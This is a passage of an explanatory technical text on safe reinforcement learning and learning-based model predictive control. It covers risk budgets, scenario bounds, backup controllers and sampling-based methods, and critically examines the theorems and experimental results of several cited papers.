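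Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, contrast the usual chance constraint with a limit on the whole operation:

$$\text{for every } t:\ \mathbf{P}(\text{safe at time } t) \ge 1-\delta \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbf{P}(\text{safe at every } t) \ge 1-\delta$$

The difference between safety at each step and safety over a whole run can be extreme. Suppose there are 100 runs of 100 steps, where run 1 has a violation only at step 1, run 2 only at step 2, and so on. Then 99% of the runs are safe at every given step, but no run is safe throughout.

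### A risk budget

The simplest remedy is to divide the total tolerance among the segments. If each of 100 segments is allowed a risk of 0.01%, the total risk is at most 1% by the union bound, even if the segments aren't independent. But this can be too conservative. If one road crossing has a risk of 0.5% and the other segments have almost none, the controller must reject the crossing, even though the risk for the whole day would be well within the limit.

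Huynh, Kogan and Frazzoli (2013), in *A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management*, instead carry a single budget q through the run. It starts at the total tolerance η and changes as events unfold, according to three rules:

1. The expected next value of q always equals its current value. A process with this property is a martingale.
2. q stays between 0 and 1.
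3. If the run ends in failure, q is 1 at the end.

The guarantee follows in one line, because the final q is 1 after a failure and at least 0 otherwise:

$$\mathbf{P}(\text{failure}) \le \mathbf{E}[q_{\text{end}}] = q_0 = \eta$$

Suppose a robot with a 10% risk budget approaches a square that is crowded half the time. It can run an 18% risk when the square is crowded if it runs only a 2% risk when the square is empty, because the average is 10%. If it ran an 18% risk when the square was crowded and 10% when it was empty, the average would be 14% and the guarantee would no longer hold. The tree search of Brázdil and colleagues adjusts its risk tolerance on the same principle.

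Huynh and colleagues also show the converse, that every policy within the total tolerance has a budget that follows these rules. The rules therefore don't exclude any acceptable policy, whereas a fixed allocation excludes some.

The budget q can't fall below the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from the current state. If the robot happens to reach a state where even the best policy fails 30% of the time, q must be at least 0.3 there, and the robot must have planned for this by accepting less risk elsewhere.

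They tested the method on a simulated point that moved through a cluttered area with random disturbances. Narrow corridors gave the cheapest route to the goal, and a detour was safer. For each tolerance, they simulated 5,000 runs:

| Tolerance for the whole run | Runs that failed | Average cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.1% | −115.5 |
| 20% | 15.6% | −65.8 |
| 10% | 10.2% | −58.0 |
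| 5% | 4.2% | −42.5 |
| 1% | 0.84% | −19.4 |

The two failure rates slightly above their tolerance could be due to chance. However, the algorithm was given the exact dynamics, the problem had only two state variables, and the theory guarantees an acceptable policy only as the number of iterations grows. A controller with a learned model would have to deduct estimated risks from its risk budget, so if the true risks were twice the estimates, it could fail twice as often as the budget allows.

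### The scenario bound

A budget needs a trustworthy risk for each plan. The union bound over candidate plans from the previous section requires a fixed list of them. Scenario optimisation, which Calafiore and Campi brought to control design in 2006, removes this restriction for convex problems. The controller draws N random disturbances, or scenarios, and finds the cheapest plan that satisfies the constraints in all of them. With a confidence of 1 − β, the plan's risk is at most ε if

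$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right)$$

Here d is the number of quantities the controller can choose, such as the acceleration at each of ten steps. For ε = 0.05, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, the bound is 40 × (13.8 + 10), which requires 953 scenarios. Increasing the confidence by reducing β to 10⁻¹² raises this only to 1,506. Reducing the risk has a larger effect, since ε = 0.01 requires 4,764 scenarios with β still at 10⁻⁶.

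In a convex problem, any weighted average of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. As a result, at most d scenarios determine the best plan, and deleting the others would not change it. Those other scenarios serve almost as a fresh test, because the plan satisfies them without having been fitted to them.

Most robot planning problems aren't convex. In the earlier example, averaging a path to the left of a tree with one to the right can give a path that hits the tree. One additional scenario can move the solution to the other side, and the number of scenarios that determine the plan can grow with N instead of being at most d. Learned neural network models usually make the problem non-convex even without obstacles. Choosing a plan with 953 scenarios therefore no longer gives a guarantee by itself, but the controller can still test the chosen plan on fresh scenarios.

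Even in a convex problem, the bound applies to each plan separately. At 50 plans per second, a controller computes 1.44 million plans in eight hours. With β = 10⁻⁶, up to 1.4 of them on average could exceed the 5% risk, and the rest could each have a risk of up to 5%. The bound also holds only if the scenarios come from the same distribution as the real disturbances.

### Always keeping a way back

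A rival approach avoids these problems by not estimating the risk of a plan at all. Koller and colleagues bound the states that the system could reach and accept a plan only if it leads back to a safe region:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the difference between a simple physical model and the recorded steps. It gives a predicted error and a standard deviation for every state and action.
2. Assume that the true error always lies within a certain number of standard deviations of the prediction.
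3. Compute an ellipsoid that contains every possible next state, then another that contains every state reachable from the first, and so on to the end of the plan.
4. Accept the plan only if all the ellipsoids satisfy the constraints and the last one lies in the safe region, where a backup controller can keep the system safe forever.
5. Execute the first action and plan again. If the search finds no acceptable plan, continue with the old one and then switch to the backup controller.

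There is always a way back as long as the assumption in step 2 holds. The assumption either holds for the whole operation or it doesn't, so the risk doesn't accumulate from plan to plan, which is a strong advantage over chance constraints. If the assumption holds with a probability of 99%, the system is safe throughout with a probability of at least 99%, whether it runs for a minute or a year.

The method also needs no examples of failure, and can rule out a kind of failure that has never happened. More data shrinks the ellipsoids and gives the controller more freedom. The planned return to safety can be short, because stopping a car requires planning much less far ahead than driving it well. Koller and colleagues therefore plan two trajectories with the same first action, a short one for safety and a longer one for performance.

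They tested this on a simulated cart that had to move to a target near the end of a rail while balancing a pole. The baseline, cautious MPC, used chance constraints but had no return plan. Each configuration ran for eight episodes, repeated six times:

| Performance horizon | Failures, cautious MPC | Failures, with return plan | Final cost, cautious MPC | Final cost, with return plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
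| 5 steps | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 steps | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With a long horizon, safety reduced performance by only 7%, although this figure includes only successful runs. The reduction was much larger with shorter horizons. If the runs were independent, the absence of failures in 48 runs implies a risk of at most about 6%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of the ellipsoids. At 15 steps, cautious MPC often failed because it found no acceptable plan and had no backup, so adding a backup controller alone might have prevented some of its failures.

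Koller and colleagues' proof requires deterministic dynamics, a known limit on how complicated the model's error can be, and a backup controller with a known safe region. In their experiments, they used a fixed two standard deviations instead of the number the theory requires, which can be much larger. They also designed the backup controller from the true dynamics, which a real user wouldn't know.

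Longer return plans aren't always better. When the same method explored the dynamics of a pendulum, a return plan of four steps worked best, because with five steps the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the safe region.

Normally distributed disturbances have no upper limit, so no ellipsoid can contain every possible next state. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) allows for such noise by planning a tube that contains the state with a chosen probability and leads to a safe region. Its filter changes a learned controller's action only when it can't find such a tube. But the guarantee is again for the probability of safety at each time step, so the risk can accumulate over a long operation.

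### Failures that a short simulation can foresee

A safe region and a backup controller aren't always available. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2021), Thomas, Luo and Ma rely instead on an assumption about how soon a violation occurs once it is unavoidable. They call a state irrecoverable if it isn't a violation yet but every possible sequence of actions leads to one, and they assume that from any such state the violation comes within H* steps, whatever the agent does.

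The car that brakes too late for the bend fits this assumption, because even with full braking it reaches the bend within three seconds, or 30 steps of 0.1 seconds. A simulation of that length is therefore enough to recognise every irrecoverable state.

The agent then gets a reward of −C at every step after a violation, forever. If ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, an unsafe action can earn at most $r_{\max}$ for H* steps before the penalties begin. A safe action can always earn at least $r_{\min}$ forever. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that the best policy never takes an unsafe action if

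$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and H* = 30, C must exceed 0.35 for γ = 0.99 and 22.6 for γ = 0.9. Stronger discounting requires a larger penalty because the agent gives less weight to what happens after 30 steps.

The dynamics here are deterministic, so the agent can't accept a small chance of failure in exchange for a higher reward. This is why Geibel and Wysotzki's objection to penalties, that they don't show how likely failure still is, doesn't apply.

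When the model is learned, Thomas and colleagues assume that it predicts a set of next states that always includes the true one. The agent values each action by the worst state in the set. If some action's worst-case value is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the theorem guarantees that the agent's choice is safe. In unfamiliar states, the predicted set may be so large that no action meets this condition, and then there is no guarantee.

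The implementation differs from the theorem in an important way, because it averages over an ensemble of models instead of using the worst prediction, which made the agent too cautious to explore. On four simulated walking and running tasks, it had far fewer violations than model-free methods and earned similar or better reward, but it still had some violations. A larger C reduced them further but slowed learning.

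### Limiting the number of unsafe episodes

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2020), in *Performance and safety of Bayesian model predictive control*, accept that some episodes will be unsafe and bound their number. At the start of each episode, their controller draws one set of model parameters at random from those plausible given the data, and plans as if they were true. It keeps a margin from the constraints, and its objective steeply penalizes violating them.

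The argument uses regret, which is the expected reward lost compared with the same controller using the true parameters. Wabersich and Zeilinger set the penalty so high that every unsafe episode adds at least a fixed amount c to the regret. Therefore

$$N_{\text{unsafe}} \le \left\lceil \frac{\text{total regret after } N \text{ episodes}}{c} \right\rceil$$

The paper's regret bound grows roughly with √N, where N is the number of episodes, so the permitted share of unsafe episodes shrinks roughly like 1/√N. (The paper gives the faster rate 1/N, which doesn't follow from that bound.) A bound of 5√N, for example, would allow 50 unsafe episodes in the first 100 and 500 in the first 10,000, so the number would keep growing even as the share fell from 50% to 5%.

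The theorem applies to the expected number of violations, averaged over the noise, and assumes that the controller would respect the tightened constraints if it knew the true parameters. It also doesn't guarantee safety in early episodes. In a simulated search task with a drone in strong wind, random parameters led the controller to explore, so it violated constraints more in the first episodes than a controller that used average parameters. This exploration made later episodes safer, but that benefit is lost if the drone crashes early.

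### Sampling-based safe reinforcement learning

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, aim for safety from the first episode and allow random noise. They limit the expected total cost of every episode to a budget d, even while the agent is still learning the dynamics. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Describe the unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process and draw M complete models from it at random.
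2. After each episode, clip every model so that it stays within the range that the data support.
3. Choose the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost is at most d − Δ in each of the M models. The policy must also visit sufficiently uncertain states to provide useful data.
4. Run the policy, add the data and repeat.
5. When no policy can meet all these requirements, drop the one about uncertain states and return the best remaining policy.

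The proof relies on M being so large that at least one model is almost certainly close to the true dynamics, with an error of at most ζ everywhere. Nobody knows which model that is, so the policy has to satisfy the constraint in all of them. The deduction Δ, called the tightening term, covers the remaining difference between the close model and reality:

$$\Delta = \zeta\,\sqrt{d_x}\;\frac{T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

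Here $d_x$ is the number of state variables, T the length of an episode, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost of a step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise. T is squared because the close model and reality can diverge at any of T steps, and each divergence can change the cost of up to T steps. More noise makes Δ smaller because it hides small differences between the models.

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within d in every episode and for the final policy. Under further conditions, the algorithm also stops after a finite number of episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those the agent can reach from its initial safe policies through a continuous series of safe policies.

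The safety proof assumes normally distributed noise and a known limit on how far the true dynamics can be from the initial model. It also assumes that at least one policy is safe, by some margin, under all dynamics within that limit. Unlike scenario optimisation, it doesn't assume that the true dynamics were drawn from the same distribution as the samples.

The guarantees can require a very large number of models, M. If a random model has a probability p of being close enough, M must satisfy $(1-p)^M \le \delta$. If each state variable independently matches with a probability of 10% and δ = 0.01, one state variable requires 44 models and four require about 46,000. Keeping the tightening term Δ below 1 can also require a very accurate model. With four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and noise of 0.1, the model error must be below 0.000005, which is 20,000 times smaller than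 the noise. Vignola and colleagues describe their bound on M as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer models suffice in practice.

The experiments therefore differ from the theorem in several ways:

| | Theorem | Gaussian process experiments | Neural network experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | Large enough to include a close one | 30 | 5 |
| Source of the models | Complete functions, clipped to fit the data | New random draw at every step in the main tests | Ensemble trained on the data |
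| Cost limit | Strict | Fixed penalty for exceeding it | Penalty adjusted during training |

Drawing a new model at every step can hide a persistent error, as in the example of the robot that drifts towards a wall. Vignola and colleagues compared this step-by-step version with two versions that kept each model for a whole episode or longer. On two simulated swing-up tasks, the step-by-step version and the one closest to the theorem had no violations. The third version, which drew new complete models after each episode, had small violations on one task. With only five repetitions, these differences are little evidence of which version is safer.

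A limit on expected cost also allows rare disasters. If a crash has a cost of 100 and the budget is 15, the agent may crash in 15% of episodes. Geibel and Wysotzki use a signal that is 1 at the first failure and 0 otherwise. If this signal is the cost, a budget of 0.01 limits the risk of failure in each episode to 1%, and the theorem guarantees this limit for all episodes at once. Over 100 such episodes, the chance of at least one failure can still be 63%.

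In experiments on both swing-up tasks, the full method, which checks several models, stayed within the cost limit, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it. The neural network version also stayed within its limits on five simulated benchmarks, with 25 runs on each.

Vignola and colleagues also used a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around tyres. They first trained the networks on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but suboptimal policy. The car then learned for 75 episodes, repeated three times. Its average cost stayed within the budget and its reward improved, while the version that used the average prediction had higher costs. The budget allowed light contact with the tyres, so the car could stay within it and still have some collisions.
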